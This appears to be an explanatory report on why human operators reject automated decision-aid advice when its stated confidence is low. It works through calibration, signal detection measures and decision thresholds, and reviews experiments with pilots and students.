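# Why operators reject automated advice when its confidence is low

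## What a confidence report says about advice and about the system

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an action to an operator, who can accept or reject it. Such aids exist for pilots who fly into icing conditions, doctors who diagnose breast cancer and military staff who allocate vehicles to missions. Many aids show how likely each recommendation is to be right, as a percentage, a coloured bar or a phrase such as "somewhat confident". Operators accept advice less often when the stated confidence is low. This is often sensible, but they also reject a lot of correct advice, even when the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong.

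Suppose an operator must send one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. The aid recommends Plan A with low confidence. The operator picks Plan B, and Plan A turns out to have been correct. The operator may have thought that this mission was hard and the aid could easily be wrong about it, or that an aid with so little confidence could not be much good in general. An observer would see the same choice in both cases, but the operator misreads the report only in the second.

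### Two hundred pieces of advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a task of this kind. Their aid was a simulation, which recommended the wrong vehicle on a quarter of 200 missions. For 67 of the students every recommendation carried a label, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the students learned in training that the labels stood for 90% and 60%. If half the advice comes at each level and the percentages are accurate, the counts are these:

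| Stated confidence | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All advice | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The 60% on a single mission is the aid's case confidence, its stated probability that this one piece of advice is correct. Reliability is the share of all the aid's advice that is correct, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of advice that is correct at that level. This aid is perfectly calibrated, because 90 of the 100 pieces of advice at 90% confidence are correct and 60 of the 100 at 60% are correct.

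*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains that a person can use a calibrated set of predictions to work out how many of the events will happen, but not which ones. Sixty of the recommendations for the hundred low-confidence missions are right and forty are wrong, but they all carry the same label, so an operator can't tell from the label whether a particular recommendation is right.

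Calibration alone does not make a confidence report useful. An aid that reported 75% on all 200 missions would also be perfectly calibrated, but *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) dismisses such a report as useless in practice. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same point with a calibrated predictor that ignores its input. A useful report also has to vary from case to case, a property that statisticians call sharpness. The gain can be measured by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct advice, 0 for wrong). This is 0.1875 for the constant 75% report and 0.165 for the 90%/60% report, and the difference of 0.0225 is exactly the variance of the 90%/60% report's stated figures.

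*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures a closely related quantity, the chance that a randomly chosen correct piece of advice carries a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, that chance is 70% for the aid in the table and 50% for the aid that always reports 75%. So the 60% label separates right advice from wrong, but only roughly.

### Why a low figure describes the case

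Suppose the hundred missions at 60% are the hard ones, and compare the aid with a rival. Both aids are right on 90 of the hundred easy missions, but the rival is right on only 50 of the hard ones. The rival is therefore right on 140 of the 200 missions, or 70%, and it reports 70% every time. Both aids are calibrated. On a hard mission, the operator sees 60% from the better aid and 70% from the rival, whose advice on such missions is no better than a coin toss. An operator who ranked the aids by these figures would choose the worse one.

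A good system should report low confidence on hard cases. The better aid could honestly report higher confidence on hard missions only if it became more accurate on them; otherwise it would be overstating its accuracy. If it reported 90% confidence on every mission, it would still be right on only 60 of the 100 hard ones, and the operator would lose the only warning that its advice on those was less reliable.

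The reliability figure depends on the mix of easy and hard missions. With 160 easy missions and 40 hard ones, the same aid will be right on 168 of the 200, or 84%. If the mix is reversed, the figure drops to 66%, although the aid has not changed.

An operator who doesn't know a calibrated aid's reliability can still estimate it from a long run of confidence reports, because their average equals the aid's reliability. Here, a hundred reports of 90% and a hundred of 60% average 75%. A long run of low reports would suggest that the aid has low reliability, at least on that kind of work. A single low report is only weak evidence of this, and it is no evidence at all to an operator who already knows that the aid is 75% reliable and that half its reports are low.

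Difficulty is a common reason for low confidence, but it is not part of the definition. Tatasciore and colleagues assigned their labels at random, in the proportions needed to make each label accurate, so missions labeled "somewhat confident" were not systematically harder. Their students could learn from the label how often the advice would be right, but not how hard the mission was.

### Why designers began to show it

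An operator who knows only that an aid is 75% reliable cannot tell which of its recommendations are more likely to be correct. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, suggested that this partly explains why pilots use automated advice poorly. In a simulator study of in-flight icing, they tested continually updated confidence reports as a remedy. Li and Steyvers similarly argue that benchmark scores give users of current AI models broad guidance, but users have to decide whether to rely on each individual answer.

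In the table, 40 of the 50 errors are in the low-confidence missions. An operator with time to double-check only 100 recommendations would come across 25 errors on average by choosing at random, and 40 by checking those with 60% confidence.

### Counting what the operator does

Compliance, or acceptance, means acting on advice. The term comes from research on alarms, where Meyer (2004) distinguished it from reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. An operator complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by taking no precautions while it is silent. An aid that gives advice on every mission is never silent, so compliance is the behaviour that matters here.

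Disuse is when an operator rejects correct advice, and misuse is when an operator accepts wrong advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, used both words more broadly, with disuse meaning the neglect of automation and misuse meaning overreliance on it, including the failure to monitor it. Experimenters can count cases that fit the narrower definitions. But these definitions classify decisions by whether the advice turned out to be correct, so a sensible decision based on the information available may still count as disuse.

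An operator who accepts all advice at 90% confidence and rejects all advice at 60% would accept 90 of 150 correct pieces of advice, a hit rate of 60%, and reject 40 of 50 wrong pieces, a correct rejection rate of 80%. Rejecting the other 60 correct pieces is disuse, and accepting the other 10 wrong pieces is misuse. Whether rejecting the 60% advice was worthwhile depends on how well the operator would have chosen without the aid.

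Hit rate and correct rejection rate both change when an operator simply becomes more suspicious, so researchers borrow two further measures from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise. Write H for the hit rate and F for the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and let z convert a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

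d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias, c, measures the operator's general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. It is negative when the operator tends to accept advice and positive when the operator tends to reject it.

Two operators working through the hundred low-confidence missions show the difference. Each forms their own view from the map and the fuel figures.

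| | Accepts, of 60 correct | Accepts, of 40 wrong | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed operator | 48 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Suspicious operator | 36 | 3 | 60% | 92.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

The suspicious operator catches five more errors but also rejects twelve more correct recommendations, with almost the same ability to tell them apart. The hit rate may therefore fall at low confidence because operators have become more willing to reject advice, even if they judge it just as well.

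### Trust, and three responses to a low figure

None of these counts measures trust, which is the operator's attitude to the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences compliance, but workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether the operator complies. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but they don't all use the word in the same way. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reported that people trusted a working AI model less when its stated confidence was below 60%, but it based this on what people did with the model's predictions, which this report calls compliance. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match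 between a person's trust and what the automation can do, which need not involve the system's stated confidence.

Separating attitude from behaviour distinguishes three responses to a low confidence figure. The first is discounting, which means giving the advice less weight. The operator sees 60%, checks the fuel figures again, and is more willing to reject the advice if they favour the other plan. Designers provide the confidence figure for this purpose, and Tatasciore and colleagues describe low confidence as a cue that checking is more likely to be worthwhile. Discounting also fits what Lee and See call temporal specificity, meaning trust that follows the automation's capability from moment to moment.

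Outright rejection means turning down all advice that comes with a low confidence figure, a rule some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots reported using. This can discard a lot of correct advice, as the 60 rejected pieces above show. But if the rule is a mistake, it is a mistake about how to decide, and it doesn't imply a poor opinion of the system. An operator may think the aid is excellent, believe its 60% figure is accurate, and still think advice isn't worth taking unless it is almost certainly right.

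An operator may also reject advice because a low confidence report lowers their opinion of the whole system. They see 60% confidence on a hard mission and conclude that the aid is worse than its record. Of the three reasons, only this one strictly misreads the report, because it treats a statement about one case as a statement about the system. Unlike the other two, which need not have these effects, it should lower the operator's estimate of the aid's reliability and may make them less willing to accept advice even at 90% confidence.

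To find that trace, an experimenter has to ask about the case and the system separately. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) uses three sets of questions, about trust in the AI's predictions, in its confidence scores and in its overall capability. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, instead varied the case and the system. They told some of their 41 students that a simulated target detector was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, and showed both groups the same confidence figures. With poor images and a figure of 75%, students reported a target on 20.3 of 24 trials with the "expert" aid and 17.8 with the "novice" one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. At 50% the gap was wider, 15.7 against 12.8. So people can use their views of the system and of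 the case at the same time. However, the percentage in that study was the chance that a target was present, so 25% meant fairly firm evidence of no target, not low case confidence in the sense used here.

Questionnaires can also miss the misreading. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, students who saw confidence labels rated their trust in the aid no differently, on average, from students who saw none. But they answered after blocks of a hundred missions that mixed low and high labels, so any loss of trust from the low labels could have been offset by a gain from the high ones.

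Some people do not read the confidence figure as a probability. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots in March 2025 about percentages shown under an answer (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Some read the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work, and several moved between meanings within a single interview. A person who reads 60% as "four tenths of this is false" has misunderstood the figure, but the misunderstanding is about the answer and need not affect their opinion of the chatbot.

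## When low-confidence advice should still be followed

Suppose the operator choosing between Plan A and Plan B has no map or fuel figures, only the aid's recommendation and its stated confidence of 60%. Suppose also that wrongly accepting the advice is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. Over a hundred such missions, the operator will be right 60 times by accepting the advice and 40 times by choosing the other plan. So an operator with two options, equally harmful errors and no evidence of their own should accept advice whenever it is more than 50% likely to be correct. Advice at 60% meets this condition, even though 60% looks low next to 90%. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) uses the same cut-off, since a person who has only a calibrated probability to go on makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more probable answer.

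### What blanket rejection costs

An operator who rejects all the low-confidence advice from the 90%/60% aid is right on 130 of 200 missions instead of 150, so accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. The table compares this with an otherwise identical aid whose low-confidence advice is right only 25% of the time.

| Low-confidence advice is right | Operator's response to it | Right on 100 high-confidence missions | Right on 100 low-confidence missions | Accuracy |
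|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | Accepts all | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| 60% of the time | Rejects all | 90 | 40 | 65% |
| 25% of the time | Accepts all | 90 | 25 | 57.5% |
| 25% of the time | Rejects all | 90 | 75 | 82.5% |

Always rejecting low-confidence advice lowers accuracy by ten percentage points with one aid and raises it by 25 with the other. Tatasciore and colleagues point out in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that low-confidence advice in McGuirl and Sarter's icing study was right only 25% of the time, so always rejecting it was a good rule for pilots using that system.

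Each rejection loses an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, correct decisions. That is 0.2 at 60% and only 0.02 at 51%. The total loss also depends on how often the advice has low confidence. If only 20 of the 200 recommendations carried the 60% label, rejecting them all would lose four correct decisions, or two percentage points of accuracy. Rejecting all low-confidence advice therefore does the most harm when such advice is common and well above the cut-off.

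If an aid choosing between two options has a calibrated confidence of 25% in one, it should recommend the other, which has a 75% chance of being right. But an operator who sees only the words "low confidence" can't tell whether the advice is right 60% or 25% of the time. They need a number, or enough feedback to work one out.

### More than two options

Suppose an operator must choose among four vehicles. The aid gives the recommended one a 40% chance of being the best choice and each of the others 20%. The advice is more likely to be wrong than right, but an operator with no other information should still accept it, because they have no way to know which of the other three would be the right one to send. Over a hundred missions, accepting the advice would give about 40 correct choices, while switching to any other vehicle would give about 20.

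Operators should follow low-confidence advice unless a single alternative is more probable than the recommended option. If four options are equally plausible initially, advice can be worth taking at any confidence above 25%. If the operator knew that another vehicle had a higher chance of being the right choice, such as 45%, they should send that one instead.

Advice that is probably wrong can still be worth following, especially when there are many options. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) describes an experiment in which 132 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from working image classifiers. The researchers counted confidence of up to 33% as low. A blind guess among 16 categories is right about 6% of the time, so advice at 30% confidence is nearly five times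 as likely to be right as a guess. But the participants could see the photographs, so their own judgment was often better than a guess.

### Adding the operator's own evidence

Operators usually have some evidence of their own about the case. The likelihood ratio, L, measures how strongly that evidence supports or opposes the advice. It is the probability of the evidence if the advice is correct, divided by its probability if the advice is wrong. A ratio of 2 favours the advice, a ratio of 0.5 counts equally strongly against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

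Before looking at the evidence, the odds that the advice is correct are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by L. The operator should accept if the result is greater than 1, which means

L > (1 − p)/p

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the equivalent rule for a person responding to an alarm. It produces very different standards at different levels of confidence:

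| Chance that the advice is correct | Threshold for L | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | Accept, unless the evidence is more than nine times as probable if the advice is wrong |
| 60% | 0.67 | Accept, unless the evidence is more than one and a half times as probable if the advice is wrong |
| 25% | 3 | Reject, unless the evidence is more than three times as probable if the advice is correct |

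When the system's confidence is 60%, an operator needs some evidence against the advice to justify rejecting it, but fairly weak evidence is enough. At 25%, the operator needs a good reason to accept the advice.

### When the operator is more accurate

Suppose an operator working alone picks the right plan on 80% of missions, whatever the aid's confidence. When this operator favours Plan B and the aid recommends Plan A, the likelihood ratio for the advice is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. This is below the threshold of 0.67 for advice given at 60% confidence, so the operator should reject that advice. With the same evidence, the operator should follow advice given at 90% confidence, because the threshold is then only 0.11.

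On the hundred low-confidence missions, this operator will disagree with the aid 44 times and be right in 32 of them. They will make 80 correct decisions by following their own view, compared with 60 by accepting all of the aid's advice. On the hundred high-confidence missions, they should accept all of the advice, which gives 90 correct decisions. The total is 170 out of 200, or 85%, compared with 75% for the aid alone and 80% for the operator alone. Li and Steyvers use the term "switch-point" for the confidence level at which the system becomes as accurate as the operator. Operators should keep their own answer below that level and take the system's above it.

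An operator who is right only 55% of the time should accept the 60% advice even when they disagree with it. They will disagree on 49 of the hundred low-confidence missions, and the aid will be right on 27 of those. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) states that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt it when the person is more accurate.

Even the 80% operator should not reject all low-confidence advice. They agree with the aid on 56 of those missions, and rejecting its advice there would mean overriding their own judgment too. Always choosing the other plan would leave them with 40 correct decisions, instead of the 80 they would get by following their own judgment.

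Combining an operator with an aid helps most when they are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar calculated this for an alarm, using d′ to measure how well the operator and the alarm each detect the event, rather than how well the operator judges advice. They found that if both have a d′ of 1, the best combined d′ is about 1.3. If the alarm's d′ is 2 and the operator's is 1, the best combined d′ is about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing.

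### Judging rejections by the odds

When the 80% operator follows the rule at 60%, the twelve correct recommendations they sensibly reject still count as disuse. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. People under-rely on a system if, when they disagree with it, they follow it less often than that decision-maker would. The framework separately measures how much people lose by following the system in the wrong disagreements.

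A sound rule can also do badly on some sets of cases. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes siding with the more confident party as rational when both are calibrated. But when the experimenters improved the calibration of people's self-confidence, errors fell where the AI's confidence matched its correctness and rose where it didn't. Even a calibrated AI will produce such mismatches, because most of the advice it gives at 60% confidence is correct.

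In a two-option task, overriding advice improves overall accuracy only if the advice is wrong in more than half of the cases where the operator overrides it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, applied this test to seven earlier clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. Overriding failed the test in four of the studies, and in all four the AI was more accurate on average than the clinicians.

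In one study, radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. They kept their own diagnosis 440 times when the AI disagreed, and the AI was right in 238 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In a study of colorectal lesions with a working AI tool, endoscopists overrode the AI 1,205 times, and it was wrong in 954 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the AI alone. Overriding the AI can therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on whether the person or the AI is better at the cases where they disagree.

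*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a less favourable result for advice that was correct 75% of the time. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They responded appropriately on 63.9% of trials, but would have done so on 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

Considering advice also takes time. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) describe a hypothetical aid that is right 70% of the time. Its user is right 60% of the time when working alone, but only 40% of the time when working in the time left after rejecting advice. If the user accepts half the advice without being able to tell good from bad, accuracy drops to 55%. If they accept 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than working alone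 but worse than the 70% they would get by accepting everything.

### When one error costs more than the other

Let C_A be the cost of accepting wrong advice and C_R the cost of rejecting correct advice. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_A, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × C_R. Without other evidence, the operator should accept when

p > C_A/(C_A + C_R)

If wrongly following advice is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for following it is a confidence of 0.5. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, use the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2. He should accept a recommendation to have the biopsy even if his chance of having cancer is only 25%.

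If accepting wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the threshold rises to 80%. The operator should then accept advice at 90% confidence and reject it at 60% unless their own evidence supports it. Advice at 60% stops being worth following once wrongly accepting it is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. That is not a large difference, so nobody can call rejecting all advice at 60% a mistake without knowing how bad each error is.

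The cost ratio multiplies the threshold for L, which becomes (C_A/C_R) × (1 − p)/p. If the cost ratio is four, an operator should follow advice given at 60% confidence only when the evidence is at least 2.67 times as probable if the advice is correct as if it is wrong.

The consequences of following advice may also differ for the operator and the employer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who are penalized when others see them relying on AI. At some levels of self-confidence, these workers keep their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right. Rejecting the advice makes sense for the worker but lowers accuracy, and it can happen even when the worker understands the confidence figure.

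### What the rule assumes

In all these formulas, p is the real chance that the advice is correct. The operator can use the system's stated confidence as p only if the system is calibrated. If advice marked 60% is right 80% of the time, the operator should use 80%.

The likelihood-ratio rule also assumes that the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's, given the correct answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI read the same evidence in the same way, the chance would still be 6.5% after the second flag.

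An operator can also reject good advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an aid reports 60% confidence because an image is blurred. The operator notices the blur and assumes it is twice as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is correct. The odds that the advice is correct fall from 1.5 to 0.75, an apparent probability of 43%, and the operator rejects it. But the 60% already accounts for the blur, so the difficulty of the case gives no further reason to prefer the other option.

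Operators also need to know how accurate they are on the low-confidence cases. An operator might be right on 70% of all missions and feel 70% sure every time. They are calibrated, and 70% is more than the aid's 60% on low-confidence missions, so they keep their own answers on those. But if the missions that are hard for the aid are also hard for people, this operator might be right on 90% of the high-confidence missions and only 50% of the low-confidence ones. Their overall accuracy would then be 70%, compared with 75% if they had accepted all of the aid's advice.

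Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it practically always defers to the same party. The exception is when a party is completely certain; even 95% confidence is not enough. Peng and colleagues argue that to do better reliably, people need either independent judgements or knowledge of how the two parties' errors are correlated.

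Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested how much this matters in a card game with 703 participants and a simulated, perfectly calibrated AI. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. For one group, the researchers biased the visible cards so that, among piles given the same AI probability, those with more red cards tended to look less red. When people in this group started with the worse guess, they switched to the better one less often than people in two other groups, one shown unbiased cards and the other shown cards biased the opposite way. The gap was at least 15 percentage points in both comparisons, although the AI was equally well calibrated for all three groups.

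## What operators do when the stated confidence drops

Experiments with both pilots and students have found that people accept advice less often as its stated confidence falls. Whether this leads to worse decisions depends on how often the low-confidence advice is right, which has varied a lot between experiments. The table shows what the lowest confidence level meant in three of them. The last column gives the best response for someone with no evidence of their own, if both kinds of error are equally bad.

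| Experiment | Participants | Meaning of the lowest level | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter, 2006 | 30 pilots | Advice right on 25% of trials | Reject the advice |
| Spain and Bliss, 2009 | 41 students | Target present on 25% of trials | Report no target |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 students | Advice right on 60% of trials | Accept the advice |

### Pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice

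McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving flight simulator. A neural network-based aid helped them detect and handle ice, which can make an aircraft stall. The researchers set how often its advice was right, so the experiment tested the pilots rather than a working icing system. Half the pilots knew only that the aid was 70% reliable. The other half saw a graph of its confidence. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) describes this graph as a trend line covering the current approach and the four before it.

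Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing stalls. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working. According to Price, the pilots without the graph made twice as many errors and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

Some pilots always disagreed with low-confidence advice, three quarters of which was wrong. By the acceptance rule, this habit was a mistake only if rejecting correct advice was more than three times as harmful as accepting wrong advice, or if the pilot had strong evidence that a particular recommendation was right. Tatasciore and colleagues see the habit as a problem because some of the advice was correct.

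These counts are only a rough guide to safety. Price points out that more than one combination of controls could keep the aircraft safe. A pilot might have avoided a stall even after rejecting correct advice, or rejected wrong advice and then chosen another bad setting. The graph also combined the aid's current confidence with its recent history, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped.

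### A low figure that meant "probably no target"

In Spain and Bliss's experiment, students looked at a simulated radar image for one second and then read a message from a simulated aid. The message always said that a target could be present, with the chance of one shown beside it as a percentage. The percentages were accurate. There was a target in 18 of every 24 images marked 75%, 12 of every 24 marked 50%, and 6 of every 24 marked 25%.

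At 25% confidence, the right answer was usually "no target". But Spain and Bliss defined compliance as reporting a target, so they counted that answer as a failure to comply. Their finding that compliance fell with confidence is therefore not evidence that students rejected good advice.

Their figures do let us test whether students responded to the percentage as strongly as they should have. The table covers the clearer of two sets of images. The number of right answers can be calculated from the average number of targets reported and the false alarm rate, which is the share of target-free images on which students reported a target.

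| Stated chance of a target | Images with a target, of 24 | Targets reported | False alarm rate | Right answers | Right answers from the percentage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 16.8 | 18 |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 14.9 | 12 |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 16.8 | 18 |

At 50%, where the aid was no help, students did better than chance by looking at the image. At 75% and 25%, they would have done slightly better by relying on the percentage alone.

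The loss was much larger with poor images. At 25%, students reported a target on nine or ten of the 24 images, and about seven of those reports were false alarms. They were right about 13 times, but would have been right 18 times if they had always reported no target. They erred by paying too little attention to the low figure.

Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, repeated the task with 115 students and excluded nine who gave the same answer every time. Students gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, whether they missed a target or reported one that wasn't there. They still reported a target on 36% of the images marked 25%.

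Price objects that the first of these radar studies confounded confidence with reliability, because the aid's stated confidence always matched how often a target was present. Any calibrated aid has this property, but it limits what the experiment can show. Students learned after each image whether they had been right, so they could have judged how far to trust each confidence level from experience instead of from the stated percentage.

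### Advice that was right 60% of the time

Of these, the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues best suits this question, because its low-confidence advice was more likely to be right than wrong. Students had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. After each mission, they learned whether the simulated aid's advice and their own choice had been right. They could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

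These are the averages for the 67 students who saw confidence labels:

| | "Somewhat confident" (60%) | "Highly confident" (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time taken over correct decisions | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.47 | 4.18 |

When confidence was lower, students accepted less of both the correct and the wrong advice. The change in response bias was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.47. This statistic is the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, and researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, so the students were reacting to the label and not to harder missions.

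Even at low confidence, the students leaned towards accepting the advice, as the negative value of c indicates. No student can have rejected all the low-confidence advice, because a single hit rate of zero would have raised the standard deviation of the hit rates above 0.10, and it was 0.08.

### Which rejections cost accuracy

Multiplying the rates by the number of missions shows what the rejections were worth. Each student had a hundred missions at each level.

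| | 60% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 8 of 60 | 8 of 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 79% | 44% |
| Right decisions | 82 | 88 |
| Right decisions if the student had accepted everything | 60 | 90 |

At 60% confidence, students rejected about 37 recommendations and were right to do so nearly four times in five. They made 22 more right decisions than they would have made by accepting everything. At 90%, more than half of their rejections were mistakes, and they would have done slightly better by accepting all the advice. The costly rejections in this experiment were of advice with high confidence. (A student who ran out of time scored an error whichever plan was right, so a few of these rejections may just be late answers.)

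It made sense for students to reject so much of the 60% advice, because this group had chosen the right vehicle 82% of the time in 20 practice missions without the aid. Someone that accurate should keep their own answer when it conflicts with advice at 60% confidence.

The students' extra suspicion of low-confidence advice also improved their decisions slightly. If they had treated it like high-confidence advice, they would have accepted two or three more correct recommendations per hundred missions, but also four more wrong ones. They would have made about 80 right decisions instead of 82.

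The acceptance rule gives a more exact test. In the standard signal detection model, a person who follows the rule will have a response bias of

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the chance that the advice is correct and ln is the natural logarithm. At 60% confidence, with the students' sensitivity of 1.87, the ideal bias is −0.22. Theirs was −0.23. At 90% confidence the ideal is −1.22, and theirs was only −0.53. Put another way, they treated advice marked 60% as if it were right about 61% of the time, and advice marked 90% as if it were right about 72% of the time.

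The second comparison is less secure than the first. In each half of the experiment, students saw only five high-confidence recommendations that were wrong. When a student accepted all five, the researchers had to enter an acceptance rate of 90% instead of 100%, because the formulas for d′ and c don't work with 100%. This correction makes the bias towards accepting look weaker than it was, but it doesn't affect the count of 88 right decisions against a possible 90.

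*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reports that in most studies people use decision aids less than they should, and that the person and the aid together are often less sensitive than the aid alone. The training in the vehicle experiment may have added to this underuse, because students were told that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and might not always recommend the best plan.

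The same behaviour would have been a mistake for a less skilled operator. Someone who is right only 55% of the time alone, and who leaned towards the 60% advice no more than these students did, would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 60% if they accepted all of it. The extra caution may also have made some students less accurate even if this doesn't show in the averages, because the ideal bias depends on each person's sensitivity.

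### Why the labels did not raise accuracy overall

The other 64 students in the vehicle experiment saw no confidence labels and did about as well. Their hit rate was 88%, compared with 89% for students with labels, and their correct rejection rate was 73%, compared with 72%. Overall, they made the right decision on about 84% of missions, compared with about 85% for students with labels. Tatasciore and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in sensitivity, bias, decision time, workload, trust or usability.

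They suggest that the extra acceptance at high confidence made up for the lower acceptance at low confidence, because each label appeared on half the advice. They add that the result might differ if "somewhat confident" were rare.

The labels could also have improved accuracy only slightly. If students with a sensitivity of 1.98, the average in this experiment, had followed the acceptance rule perfectly, they would have made about 174 right decisions in 200 knowing only that the aid was 75% reliable, and about 177 with the labels. A confidence report helps most when it changes what the operator should do, and an operator with no other evidence should respond to advice the same way whether the stated confidence is 60% or 90%. In the icing experiment, the best response was to accept advice at high confidence and reject it at low confidence, which may be why the pilots benefited from the graph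 and the students got so little from the labels.

Price found a similar null result in 2012 with a simulated aid that recommended prescription drug plans. People who saw the aid's confidence trusted it about as much and performed about as well as people who didn't, and Price doubted whether they had used the information at all. The vehicle experiment is a reason to be careful with that inference, because its two groups also looked alike, and only comparing the two labels within one group showed that students were using them.

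### More information about the aid's reasoning

A student might reject low-confidence advice because they can't see how the aid arrived at it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by giving every student two versions of the display. The basic version showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of being spotted. The fuller version also showed the score it calculated for each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it included, so a student could see when the aid had left something out or got a number wrong.

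The fuller version helped just as much at high confidence as at low confidence. The researchers had expected it to help most at low confidence, when students had the most reason to check. Among students who saw labels, the hit rate rose from 85% to 89% for low-confidence advice, with almost no change in the correct rejection rate, and from 89% to 93% for high-confidence advice.

The gap in response bias between the high-confidence and low-confidence labels was about the same with both displays. Response bias went from −0.48 at high confidence to −0.17 at low confidence with the basic display, and from −0.57 to −0.29 with the fuller one. Inspecting the aid's working helped students judge its advice, but they were still more suspicious of advice with the lower label. This was reasonable because the researchers had tied the labels to how often the advice was right, which students couldn't learn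 from the working.

### Time and workload

Students took 1.7 seconds longer to make correct decisions when the stated confidence was low, and they rated their workload about 0.3 points higher. Taking longer makes sense when 40 of the 50 errors carry the low-confidence label. But the extra time did not make students significantly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

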